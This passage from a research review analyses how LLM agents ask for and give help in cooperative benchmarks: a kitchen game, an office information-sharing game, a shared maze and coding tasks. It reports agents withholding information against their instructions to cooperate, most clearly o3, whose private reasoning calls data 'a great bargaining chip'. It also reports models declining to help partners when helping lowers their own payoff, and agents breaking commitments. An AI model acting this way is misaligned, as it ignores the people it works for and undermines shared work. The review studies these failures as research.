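This is the strongest evidence in the paper that attention contributes to the failures. The prompt's wording and the models' training stayed the same, so the models already had what they needed to get many of the failed requests and responses right. This agrees with Experiment C, where the models could compose the later requests when these were at the top of the recipe.

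Some failed cases may succeed on a second attempt even without the intervention, because the Qwen models choose their words with some randomness. If a model gets a certain request right three times in ten, about 30 percent of its failures on that request will succeed when they are simply run again. Measuring the intervention's effect therefore requires rerunning the same cases with and without it. A further comparison, with an equally large shift of attention in some other direction, would show whether the pattern from the successful cases matters or whether any disturbance would help.

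Taking the target pattern from successful cases also limits the result. These cases may differ from failed ones in more than attention, for instance because they come from easier moments in the recipe. Finding the pattern also requires cases already marked as successes. The cooking game provides them because every dish has a reference trajectory, but most work that people would give to agents has none.

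The evidence is also narrow because it comes from only two models in one family. Sun and colleagues found that RC exceeds IC in most models with at least 14 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 7B is smaller than that. It finished 8 percent of the level 1 dishes and none at higher levels, so many of its failures may have little to do with the gap between RC and IC. Only the 72B model is in the size range where Sun and colleagues found that gap.

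Repairing a failure gives only limited evidence of its cause. *DoVer* (2025) presents a method for testing hypotheses about why a group of agents failed, by changing the suspected message or plan and rerunning the task. On two sets of tasks for general-purpose assistants, the method turned 18 and 28 percent of the failures into successes. It confirmed or refuted between 30 and 60 percent of the hypotheses and left the rest undecided. A successful repair shows that the change was sufficient to rescue the task, but the original fault may lie elsewhere, because a change at one point can compensate for a mistake at another.

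Sun and colleagues attribute the attention pattern to pretraining that mostly involves tasks for a single agent, which would give a model little practice in dividing work with a partner. This is plausible, but altering attention in a model that is already trained cannot show how the pattern arose. Both Qwen models were also trained to follow instructions after pretraining, which could have produced the same pattern. Testing the explanation would require comparing models that were trained differently.

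### Is it a problem with cooperation?

A cook working alone could also lose its place in a recipe. None of the three recipe experiments includes a lone cook that has all the tools and works through the same recipe, so they can't show how much of the decline comes from having to make requests. If the lone cook also repeated steps or skipped ahead, the main problem would be following a procedure, and the requests would only make that problem visible.

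The intervention on the Qwen models may have worked because it helped them read a long prompt, in which case it might have helped just as much with a task for one agent. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2026) makes this a serious possibility. It describes how relevant information gets lost among irrelevant text as a conversation between agents grows, which hurts performance. Its remedy also steers each agent's attention without further training.

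*The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents* examines the same kitchen but changes the scaffold (the instructions and software around a model) instead of the model's attention. When the scaffold clearly stated how the agents should collaborate, larger models did better, whether they worked with copies of themselves or with other models. Without such a statement, the models struggled to find an effective way of working together, and size no longer helped consistently. An agent cooking alone would not need collaboration rules, so a failure that depends on them is hard to attribute to general trouble with recipes.

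Simpler tasks can separate these problems better. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* criticises Overcooked and similar games as too complex to isolate basic coordination abilities, and uses minimal games in which partners must coordinate without having practised together. Leading models failed at these games too, because they had a limited understanding of the coordination problem and reasoned poorly about what their partner would do. They probably didn't fail because they lost track of the current step, since there was no long recipe to follow. An agent may thus need both to keep its place in the task and to anticipate its partner, and the recipe experiments test only the first ability.

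## Experiments that separate asking from answering

Yadav and colleagues had software play one side of the exchange so that a partner's mistakes wouldn't affect a model's score. Four of the eight models they tested did better at answering than at asking, as did most of the larger models in the kitchen task. The other four did better at asking.

### An office where sharing is free

Ten agents running on the same model work at a simulated company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or the sales for one quarter, and each piece starts with a single agent. Every agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces that the software picks at random. One sample task calls for a market analysis that combines second-quarter sales, data on two regions and a study of one customer group. An agent that holds all four pieces can submit the task,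 which earns $10,000, and then gets a new one.

On its turn, an agent can send messages, share information and submit tasks as often as it likes. A public directory lists who holds each piece of information, and an agent that shares a piece keeps a copy. Asking and sharing are free. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to maximise the whole system's revenue by cooperating with the others. Agents can also send a false value, which halves the revenue the receiving agent earns from any task that uses it.

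An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits. Sharing a piece with a colleague does not change that revenue, so the only reason to share is the instruction to maximise the group's total. Yadav and colleagues call this mismatch the instruction-utility gap.

The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever anyone asks for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A request in one round allows a submission in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in a run. Software that followed this policy averaged 204 because the pieces spread over time, so agents more often already had what they needed. Yadav and colleagues use 204 as the ceiling.

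No model came close to it when handling both sides of the exchange. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 161 tasks. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, completed only 34, although its agents exchanged 29 messages per completed task, against three for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Output had almost no correlation (0.16) with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. That is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter, because with eight models only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would stand out from chance.

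### Results with one side automated

In the Auto-Request condition, the software asks the listed holders each round for every piece an agent lacks, and the models decide whether to send the pieces. In the Auto-Fulfill condition, the software truthfully grants every request, and the models decide what to ask for and when to submit. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

| Model | Answering (Auto-Request) | Asking and submitting (Auto-Fulfill) | Answering minus asking | Nothing automated |
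|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4 | 25.6 | +60.8 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.1 | 14.4 | +15.7 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7 | 80.3 | +10.4 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1 | 89.2 | +9.9 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.5 | 75.5 | −5.0 | 45.8 |
| o3-mini | 17.2 | 92.1 | −74.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.6 | 95.3 | −76.7 | 38.6 |
| o3 | 15.2 | 94.9 | −79.7 | 16.9 |

Each figure is the average of five runs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the 95 percent confidence intervals of the two conditions overlap, so these models may be equally good at both. Claude Sonnet 4's gap is about as small as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The models split evenly between the two groups, but three are far better at asking and only one is far better at answering.

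Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest example of a model that answers better than it asks. It completed 62 tasks with nothing automated and 52 when the software granted all its requests, a difference that could be due to chance. When the software made the requests, Gemini completed 176 tasks, so its own requests were holding it back. o3 showed the opposite pattern, completing 34 tasks with nothing automated, 31 when the software asked, and 194 when the software answered.

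The three models that were far better at asking are all reasoning models from OpenAI. OpenAI's training may explain this, but eight models are too few to separate the effect of the developer from that of reasoning. The results do show that not all LLM agents find asking harder than answering.

### Why asking is easier in the office

An agent in the office has less to work out than the cook. It compares the four pieces its task needs with the pieces it holds, uses the directory to find who has the missing ones, and asks for them. It cannot ask too early, and asking twice does no harm. A model that asks well under these conditions might still fail without a directory, when it has to find out for itself which partner can help.

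Two models struggled even with this simple form of asking, although their Auto-Fulfill results also depend on whether they submit their tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents submitted 66 percent of the tasks for which they held all four pieces, and GPT-4.1-mini agents submitted 78 percent. If they had submitted all of these tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash would have completed about 79 tasks (39 percent of the ceiling) and GPT-4.1-mini about 38 (19 percent). The true figures might be somewhat higher, because each submission brings a new task, but missing requests still account for most of the shortfall.

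In the office, an agent asks for help with its own tasks but answers to help with someone else's. A model that puts its own tasks first would therefore ask well and answer badly, even if it were not especially good at taking the initiative. In the kitchen, both agents work on the same dish, so asking and answering serve the same goal. This difference may partly explain why some models show the opposite pattern in the office, asking better than they answer.

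### Talk of bargaining

Yadav and colleagues also looked at the private thoughts that the models write at each turn. They searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, having leverage or a bargaining chip, and putting one's own tasks first. They left out phrases such as "wait for", which may only mean that an agent expects a reply.

Such phrases appeared in 39.3 percent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 percent of GPT-5-mini's and 2.7 percent of DeepSeek-R1's. For the other five models, the figure was 0.3 percent or less. One of o3's thoughts describes a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Although the rules of the office do not mention a market, words such as "trade" and "leverage" appeared 27 times per thousand words in o3's thoughts, 14 times in GPT-5-mini's and about once in Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

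Yadav and colleagues conclude that the weak models understood the game and chose their strategies deliberately. For o3, the evidence does suggest unwillingness to cooperate.

The thoughts may be rationalisations, though, especially since the required format has agents write their actions before their thoughts. Searching for phrases can also produce false matches, since a search for "withhold" would match a thought like "no reason to withhold this".

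Some of o3's bargaining may rest on a misunderstanding. In one thought, it plans to wait for replies before sending anything so that it can "retain what I need", but senders keep a copy of everything they send. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix has instructions to "transfer" information but doesn't include this rule. An agent could work it out, since its list of holdings doesn't shrink after it sends something. Rerunning the experiment with the rule in the prompt would show how much of the bargaining remains.

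o3-mini showed almost no sign of bargaining, with only 0.1 percent of its thoughts matching the phrases. The runs that supplied those thoughts averaged 27 completed tasks, compared with 103 in the main experiment, so the model can do very badly with almost no talk of holding back.

### Too many requests at once

When the software made the requests for the agents, o3-mini's output fell from 50.4 to 17.2 percent of the ceiling, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 38.6 to 18.6 percent. Withholding alone does not easily explain these drops, because an agent that ignores some requests should do no worse when its colleagues request everything they need on time.

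Overload is another possible explanation. Each agent starts a run with a tenth of the information, so it lacks about 3.6 of the four pieces needed for each task, or 7.2 for its two tasks. With ten agents, the software would send about 72 requests in the first round, or about seven to each agent. It repeats unanswered requests every round, and once several agents hold a piece, it sends the request to all of them. Requests therefore accumulate for any agent that falls behind.

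The appendix partly supports this explanation. When o3-mini agents made their own requests, 94.6 percent of the requests received a truthful reply, about as many as with the best models, compared with 76.5 percent when the software made the requests. Under Auto-Request, the agents also submitted only 60.7 percent of the tasks for which they held all the pieces, down from 95.4 percent. A wish to keep information from others cannot explain that drop, because an agent that fails to submit a task loses its own revenue.

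Some of the shortfall under Auto-Request came from tasks that agents could have submitted but didn't, so Yadav and colleagues are too narrow in attributing all of it to agents that withhold, delay or alter information. But even if o3-mini had submitted everything it could, it would have reached only about 58 tasks, or 28 percent of the ceiling, mostly because the information did not arrive or arrived too late.

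Even so, a moderate number of missing replies can stop most of the work, so o3-mini's output of 17 percent does not mean that it ignored 83 percent of the requests. A task needs all four pieces, and an agent cannot exchange a stuck task for a new one. A colleague who never sends a certain piece can block half of an agent's capacity until someone else obtains that piece.

*The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies* (2026) also suggests that incoming messages can be a bottleneck, because reading every message takes more resources as agents handle more exchanges at once, and unread requests can prevent coordination across a whole network. Agents in that paper choose which messages to read, whereas the office prompt includes the message history, so an office agent is more likely to lose track of a request than never to see it.

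If overload caused the fall under Auto-Request, it probably came from the number of requests open at the same time rather than the length of the history. In normal play, o3-mini completed 5.5 tasks per round in ten-round runs and 5.2 in thirty-round runs, although the record of messages and actions grew much longer.

Doubling the group from ten to 20 agents gives weaker evidence of overload in o3-mini than the published figures suggest. Yadav and colleagues report that the model's efficiency at turning available information into submitted tasks dropped from 95.4 to 46.8 percent, but the two percentages measure different things. The first is the share of feasible tasks that the ten agents submitted, while the second matches the number of tasks the 20 agents completed divided by 400, roughly the ceiling for the larger group. Calculated the second way, o3-mini fell only from 51 to 47 percent,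 while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 42 to 20 percent.

A better test would keep the requests automated but vary how many each agent receives per round. If o3-mini answered nearly all of them when it received few, overload would be the likely reason it ignored requests before. If it still ignored a quarter, unwillingness or some other problem with answering would be more plausible.

### Instructions, a bonus and hidden standings

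Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the original set-up, in which the models both ask and answer. The first added a policy to the prompt, telling agents to request all the information they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as they can. The second paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information it shared. The third hid public system messages, the agent's own earlier thoughts, and the board that shows how much revenue each agent has earned. The table shows the average number of completed tasks, out of a possible 204.

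| Model | No change | Explicit policy | Sharing bonus | Hidden standings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |

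In a plain-language summary, Yadav and colleagues describe clear instructions as the fix for models that struggle to act, and a small reward as the fix for models that hold back. The results don't fit this division neatly. GPT-5-mini was nearly perfect at asking and poor at answering, so the reward should have suited it best, but it gained more from the instructions. o3-mini also gained slightly more from the instructions than from the reward. Because the instructions cover asking, answering and submitting, an improvement does not show which of these had been the problem.

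Only o3 responded much more strongly to the bonus, which fits the bargaining in its thoughts. With the bonus, the proportion of requests that received a truthful reply rose from 60 to 69 percent, and the proportion of feasible tasks that o3 submitted rose from 45 to 77 percent, even though the bonus doesn't reward submitting. If o3 had still submitted only 45 percent of feasible tasks, it would have completed about 58 tasks instead of 100. Perhaps agents that spend less effort on negotiating lose track of fewer tasks. Even with the bonus, o3 reached less than half the ceiling, so unwillingness to share for free was not its only problem.

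Hiding the standings helped o3-mini more than either of the other changes did. Yadav and colleagues suggest that comparisons with other agents had led some models to compete. But the same change also removed the system messages and old thoughts, so the improvement could equally come from a shorter prompt with fewer distractions. Testing this would require hiding only the revenue board. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse without the standings, but its results varied so much between runs that the decline may be due to chance.

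### When helping costs something

Agents in the office lose nothing by sharing, so their unwillingness is surprising. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested newer models in a setting where helping a partner reduces the helper's own reward. Each agent has a set of options, one of which is unsafe. Only its partner can find out which one, and to do so the partner must pay for the information and give up a reward of 0.35 for its own work. Nobody requests the information, so the experiment tests whether agents offer help unasked.

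In one version, scripted partners made the consequences certain: the team succeeded if the agent paid for the information and failed otherwise. Malenfant varied the price k and the share α of the team's reward that went to the agent. Paying left the agent itself better off if

α > 0.35 + k

At a price of 0.10, for example, paying benefited the agent only if it received more than 45 percent of the team's reward. With a smaller share, paying still benefited the team but left the agent worse off.

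OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this boundary almost exactly. It never paid when paying would have left it 0.05 worse off, and always paid when it would have been 0.05 better off. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 paid in 98 percent of the cases in which it stood to lose, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46 percent. All three models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so poor arithmetic does not explain these differences. A model can correctly identify that a partner needs help and how to provide it, and still decline because helping would lower its own payoff.

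The results also depended on the set-up. When two copies of Fable played the full game without scripted partners, they looked up the information in only 56 percent of cases at a price of zero and in 6 percent at a price of 0.15. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence of how willing a model is to help in general.

### How often agents ask for favours and grant them

In the office, the prompt includes an instruction to cooperate. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) measured how often agents help each other without such an instruction in *The Helpful Agent Problem*. Two agents running on the same model have separate programming tasks and no shared reward, and one needs a change to a file that the other owns.

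| Set of tasks | Tasks in which the agent asked the owner | Requests that the owner granted | Tasks with an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FavorBench (small artificial projects) | 43.9% | 51.0% | 1.4% |
| CooperBench (real open-source projects) | 70.4% | 83.3% | 3.9% |

Owners who did not make the change usually did nothing, but sometimes approved of it without acting. The table cannot show whether asking is harder than granting, because agents were instructed to send such requests to a reviewer, who was unavailable. An agent that did not ask the owner was following instructions, so its silence does not show a lack of initiative.

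The rates also differed widely between models. On FavorBench, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash asked the owner in fewer than 10 percent of tasks, but owners granted at least 83 percent of those requests. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 asked in about 55 percent of tasks, and owners granted about 40 percent of the requests. On CooperBench, the same Claude model asked in 87 percent of tasks, and owners granted 97 percent of the requests.

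Owners helped far less often when they had fewer turns. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on FavorBench, owners did the other agent a favour in 86 percent of tasks when they had 15 turns, 43 percent when they had eight, and none when they had four, although they still completed nearly all their own tasks. When Choudhury and colleagues kept the four-turn limit but told owners to help when possible, the figure rose to 87 percent. Four turns were enough to help, but without the instruction owners used them only for their own work.

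## Experiments that change who opens the conversation

Asking and answering are different jobs in the kitchen and serve different agents' tasks in the office, which could make asking look harder or easier than it is. A fairer comparison gives both agents the same job and equal information and changes only who speaks first. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues made this comparison with a maze in *The Collaboration Gap*.

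### Two halves of a maze

The maze is a six-by-six grid, and about 30 percent of its cells are walls. Each agent gets a copy with roughly half the cells hidden, and any cell hidden on one map is visible on the other. The agents can move only to a neighbouring cell, both must agree on every move, and stepping into a wall ends the game. No rule covers how to describe a cell or who should propose a move. The agents are also urged to hurry because the game is timed, which may discourage long messages.

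The conversation ends when an agent writes a code word, or after 50 turns. Another model then extracts the agreed route, and software checks it against the real maze under many possible numbering schemes, keeping the most favourable reading. The score is

(a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance remaining from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route takes eight steps and the pair gets stuck two steps from the goal, the score is 0.75. A pair that walks into a wall on its first move scores 0, and one that ends up farther from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

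Davidson and colleagues first tested 32 models alone. With the whole map, half were nearly perfect. When a single model received both half-maps at once, about a third of the models did significantly worse. When two copies of the same model each received one half-map, nearly all the models did worse than alone. Long conversations probably did not cause this drop, since most took 20 to 40 short messages and few failures came from reaching the turn limit. Part of Claude Sonnet 4's drop is an artefact, because its copies sometimes explored the maze separately, which the grading software could not interpret.

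In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the design to 32 kinds of puzzle and found a similar loss in most cases. A single model that received both partial views kept 93 to 99 percent of the score it got with the complete puzzle. Splitting the views between two copies of the model accounted for 80 to 86 percent of the total loss, so the main difficulty was working through a partner rather than combining the information.

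### How much the order matters

Davidson and colleagues then paired different models and ran each pair in both orders, at least 50 times per order. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini.

| Opens the conversation | Answers | Score | Mazes fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | o3 | 0.62 | 31% |
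| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

In a conversation between two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, replacing the copy that answers with o3 raises the score by 0.23, while replacing the copy that opens raises it by 0.38. In both cases o3 takes part in the whole conversation and sends about half the messages, and it can veto any bad move even when it speaks second. Its presence alone therefore does not explain why it helps more as the opener.

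This pair shows a larger effect than most. The paper's tables cover 33 pairs of different models in both orders. Here, the stronger model in each pair is the one that scores higher with a copy of itself. When the stronger model opened, 25 pairs did better, six did worse and two tied, with an average gain of about 0.07. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, and the same models appear in many pairs, but the direction is fairly consistent. The effect was largest for Grok-3-mini with GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 0.74 when Grok opened and 0.42 when it did not. For o3 with GPT-4.1, the score was 0.76 in both orders.

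The stronger model is also not necessarily the better opener. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash together scored 0.77 when Pro opened and 0.85 when Flash did, although this difference could be due to chance. Davidson and colleagues noticed that Pro tends to write short messages, which was no problem with copies of itself but made work with weaker partners harder.

The advantage of a strong opener may not extend far beyond mazes. Sun, Wang and colleagues paired each of three strong models with the weak GPT-4.1-nano and averaged the scores over all their puzzles. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, changing which model opened moved the score by 0.01 or less. With GPT-5, the pair did slightly better when the weak model opened (0.76 against 0.71). About two thirds of these puzzles don't involve navigation but tasks such as working out family trees and meeting schedules, where people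 and events already have names that both agents can use. Order may matter most when partners first have to agree on what to call things. The newer strong models may also be better at recovering when a conversation begins badly.

Opening the conversation can also lead an agent to reveal more private information. In *CalBench* (2026), agents schedule meetings while trying to keep private information to themselves. Speaking first mainly affected how much they revealed, and had less effect on schedule quality. On a measure of excess privacy loss, first speakers scored 4.71 and later speakers 3.78. In the maze, agents have nothing to hide, so an opener can disclose everything it sees.

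### What a good opening contains

Davidson and colleagues compare an opening message from o3 with one from GPT-4.1-mini. In its message, o3 defines the coordinates by placing row 0, column 0 at the top left corner. It lists all 36 cells with their coordinates and contents, and marks the hidden ones. It then asks what is in the cells it cannot see, especially the two next to the start, and where its partner is.

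GPT-4.1-mini greets its partner and suggests sharing what they see around the start. It reports a clear cell to the right and a hidden one below, and asks what the partner sees. It gives no coordinates and mentions the goal without giving the goal's location.

In both messages, the agent takes the initiative and asks a question, but the vague question leaves the partner to decide which cells to describe and how, while the precise one only requires it to look up particular cells. GPT-4.1-mini's weakness here is therefore in writing a good opening message. The experiment cannot show whether the model would start a conversation unprompted, because the software always makes one agent speak first.

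Much of what o3 does in its opening is grounding, which means making sure partners mean the same thing by what they say. Without it, two copies of Grok-3 ended up using different coordinate systems. One listed cells by row and then column but didn't say so, and the other put the column first. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same in both systems, so nothing alerted them to the mismatch.

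The opener proposed moving right to (1,2), which was clear. The partner objected that its own map showed a wall at (1,2), but in the opener's numbering that wall was at (2,1), directly below the start. The opener had also wrongly listed (2,1) as clear, although its map did not show that cell. It then withdrew its correct proposal, and the two agreed to move down, into the wall. They made this mistake despite the rule that both must agree, because the pair of numbers they agreed on meant a different cell to each of them.

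A poor opening can also affect what a capable partner does next. In one conversation, GPT-4.1-mini began by suggesting a move to the right. o3 agreed and introduced coordinates, but it described only part of its map and proposed another single step, whereas it had shared its whole map when it opened a conversation itself. Davidson and colleagues call this style imitation, and they also found it in the other direction. When o3 opened with coordinates and a list of cells, GPT-4.1-mini adopted the same notation and reported on the cells o3 had asked about.

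Three of the cells that GPT-4.1-mini reported as unknown were also unknown on the map o3 had sent in its opening message. Every cell is visible on at least one map, so one of the agents must have misread its own. A precise request makes a useful answer more likely, but the partner still has to read its map correctly.

### Why a proposed move is not enough

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* includes a proof that even perfect reasoners can get stuck on a partner's opening proposal if they exchange only proposed actions. An agent that follows its partner's opening proposal is therefore not necessarily too deferential.

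Suppose two agents must choose between options A and B. Three facts, b₁, b₂ and b₃, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The opener knows b₁ and b₃, and its partner knows b₂. The probability that A is correct is

0.5 + 0.20 × b₁ + 0.15 × b₁b₂ + 0.10 × b₁b₂b₃

The opener does not know b₂, so the last two terms average out to zero for it. It proposes A if b₁ is +1 and B if b₁ is −1. The partner can work out b₁ from this proposal and add its own fact, but it does not know b₃. Its estimate is 0.5 + b₁ × (0.20 + 0.15 × b₂). The bracket is positive whether b₂ is +1 or −1, so the partner always agrees with the opener. The opener therefore learns nothing about b₂ from the agreement and has no reason to change its mind.

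The agents end up with the worse option whenever b₂ is −1 and b₃ is +1, which happens a quarter of the time. In that case the full sum is 0.5 − 0.05 × b₁, which favours the option they rejected. If they had exchanged exact probabilities, the opener could have learned b₂ from the partner's reply and corrected its choice.

An opening such as "let's move right" also leaves out how strongly the evidence supports the move. Asking LLM agents to add probabilities did not reliably help in the maze, because the numbers they wrote were often biased. The agents did better once software corrected these biases using earlier results. o3 avoids the problem more simply by opening with its part of the map.

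### Do pairs with more grounding do better?

Davidson and colleagues also analysed 50 conversations from each of 53 pairs, because two example messages cannot show that grounding explains the scores. Language models marked whether each agent made sure that both agents meant the same start and goal, shared its map, and tried to merge the two maps, for up to six points per conversation. A pair could earn two more points by merging the maps at the outset, or one by merging them gradually. The total divided by eight gives a grounding score between 0 and 1.

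Across the pairs, this score had a correlation of 0.69 with success in the maze. Full grounding was associated with a maze score about 0.30 higher than no grounding, after adjustment for factors such as model strength and maze difficulty. Grounding was also associated with more planning. Conversations in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, while those in which they worked step by step averaged 0.47.

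Planning ahead seemed to help only when the agents had done the grounding. With a grounding score of zero, planning made no detectable difference, while with a score of one, it was associated with a gain of about 0.24. This makes sense because an agent that knows only half the map cannot plan a safe route through the other half.

The analysis is still weak evidence that grounding causes success. A more capable model may both share its map and read it more accurately, and grouping models into weak, medium and strong removes only part of that difference. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a moderately influential unmeasured factor could account for the part of the association explained by planning. The grounding score also covers both agents over the whole conversation, so it does not measure the opening separately.

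Sun, Wang and colleagues checked whether each pair's claims had a source in what either agent could see, whether anyone asked a specific question, whether the agents combined their views, and whether the receiver rechecked the answer. Most failed conversations lacked at least two of these, but 13.9 percent lacked only a specific question. In one logic puzzle, two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues and drawing conclusions, but neither asked for the clue it needed, and they got one of twelve answers right.

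### Borrowing a stronger model for the first message

When o3 opens a conversation with GPT-4.1-mini, it also contributes to every later exchange. To separate the effect of its opening message from that of its later ones, Davidson and colleagues used a method they call relay inference. In the shortest version, o3 writes the first message and GPT-4.1-mini replies. A second copy of GPT-4.1-mini then replaces o3 and reads the earlier messages as if it had taken part from the start. The two copies finish the maze together.

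A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of both weak models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only half the map when it wrote the message, so it could not have given away a complete route. The improvement is the paper's best evidence that the opening itself matters, because o3 contributed nothing afterwards.

Bringing o3 in late worked less well. Two copies of a weak model started the conversation, and o3 replaced one of them after two, four, six or eight messages. The longer the weak models had talked, the harder it was for o3 to recover, and it struggled once they had exchanged more than four messages. Davidson and colleagues suspect that o3 imitated the weak models' style. The rules of the game could also explain the result, because the game is lost once the pair agrees to step into a wall. To tell these explanations apart, one could count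 only the runs in which the pair was still on a valid path when o3 arrived.

A good opening helps a weak partner because it replaces an open problem with a list of things to do. The partner can reuse the opening's notation, look up the cells that o3 named, and say whether it agrees, instead of having to choose a notation, decide what to share, work out what it needs to know, and suggest a first move. Davidson and colleagues describe this as reducing coordination to instruction-following, which instruction tuning trains models to do.

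*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes three requirements: the form of the message must preserve the necessary information, the sender must select the relevant evidence, and the recipient must use it correctly. By fixing the notation and naming the cells it needs, o3 does much of what the first two require for its partner's reply. But it can't ensure that the weak models use the combined map correctly, which they have to do alone in the relay.

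The first message may also matter so much because models often use later ones poorly. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models a fixed allowance of words to spread over two, four, eight or sixteen turns. With two turns, one agent summarises what it knows and the other answers at once. In most cases, results stayed level or got worse with more turns, even though partners could then ask follow-up questions. In a task where partners had to identify a photograph, even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its sixteen turns on average, leaving much of its allowance unused. The agents often settled on an answer when they could have asked another question.

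The relay does not show which part of o3's message raised the scores. In it, o3 sets a notation, gives half the map in a readable form and asks precise questions, and only the questions are requests. If a message with the notation and the map but no questions raised the scores just as much, the benefit would come from sharing information well, and the maze would show less about asking than it seems to.

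## What records of agents at work show about asking and answering

The software that runs the maze makes one agent speak first and the other reply. In longer tasks, agents can often decide whether to write to a partner and whether to answer. Several research groups have given agents this freedom, read the transcripts and sorted the failures into categories. The transcripts include agents that never asked and agents that never answered, but how common each failure is depends heavily on the set-up and on what the categories can capture.

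### Agents that neglected their own goal

*Your Co-Workers Matter* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies two agents building a structure from coloured blocks. Each agent knows only its own part of the structure and its own stock of blocks. In the independent tasks, each can finish its part alone. In the skill-dependent tasks, an agent lacks a colour it needs and must get its partner to place those blocks. In the goal-dependent tasks, one agent's part may also rest on the other's, so they have to agree on an order. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

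Wu and colleagues went through all 73 failures by hand and describe two recurring errors.

| Error | Share of errors in skill-dependent tasks | Share of errors in goal-dependent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent helped its partner and neglected its own goal | 37.5% | 55.6% |
| The agent did not seek information it needed from its partner | 11.1% | 25.0% |

The 11.1 percent is therefore a share of the errors in one type of task, not the rate at which agents failed to ask. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with 73 failures, because they would require at least 72 errors in the skill-dependent tasks and at least 36 in the goal-dependent tasks. Either some failures contained several errors, or the paper has swapped two of the figures. In both cases, agents neglected their own goal more often than they failed to seek information.

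In one example, an agent wanted to place green blocks while its human partner wanted to place blue ones, and the agent gave up its own plan in order to help. Such an agent responds readily, but its own part stays unbuilt, just as it would if the agent had failed to ask for help. So the first row of the table may hide further failures to ask. The basic agents were also poor at offering help. They stopped once they had finished their own part in 56 percent of the skill-dependent tasks and 42 percent of the goal-dependent ones.

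Pairs of a person and an agent succeeded slightly more often than pairs of agents, but people often did more of the work when the agent struggled. They noticed and fixed the agent's mistakes in 13 percent of the skill-dependent tasks and 8 percent of the goal-dependent ones. About one person in seven cooperated poorly.

Wu and colleagues then made two additions to the agents' prompts. Before each action, the agents wrote down what their partner probably wanted, which blocks it had and what it would do next. They also reviewed their past actions, helped by a program that checked the structure for mistakes, and reconsidered whether to take the lead or be more persuasive. Together, these raised the completion rate by 30 percentage points. One agent whose human partner had ignored its request asked again and gave the exact positions of the yellow blocks it needed. Writing about the partner helped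 even without the review, but part of the total gain may have come from the checking program rather than from better asking.

### Messages that nobody answers or uses

Choudhury and colleagues took one of their two sets of tasks from *CooperBench*, a benchmark by Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026). In its original form, two agents each add a feature to the same software project, and neither can see the other's copy of the code. At the end, software merges their changes and tests both features. Two GPT-5 agents succeeded in 183 of the 652 tasks, while a single GPT-5 agent writing both features succeeded in 315.

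A message appears in the partner's next prompt, but the partner doesn't have to respond. In the kitchen, a message opens a conversation in which the agents take turns. Without turn-taking, an agent has to notice a question, remember it while working on its own feature, and use one of its 100 permitted actions to reply. This makes answering more like asking, because the agent has to decide to send a message.

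Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned a cause to each. The CooperBench documentation gives the same percentages for more than 200 failed attempts, but the paper describes only 50.

| Cause | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent carried on as if work that its partner had clearly announced did not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent did not do what it had promised |
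| Communication | 26% | The agents did not get information, questions or answers across |

The expectation failures happen mostly because the receiving agent has the partner's message but does not take it into account. They differ from ignored requests because the partner had announced something rather than asked for it. The communication failures include unanswered questions. In one run, an agent noticed a problem and asked the right partner a clear question, "Which approach would you prefer?", but never got an answer, so both agents continued with assumptions that may have been incompatible. Such cases count against the idea that agents answer reliably when asked.

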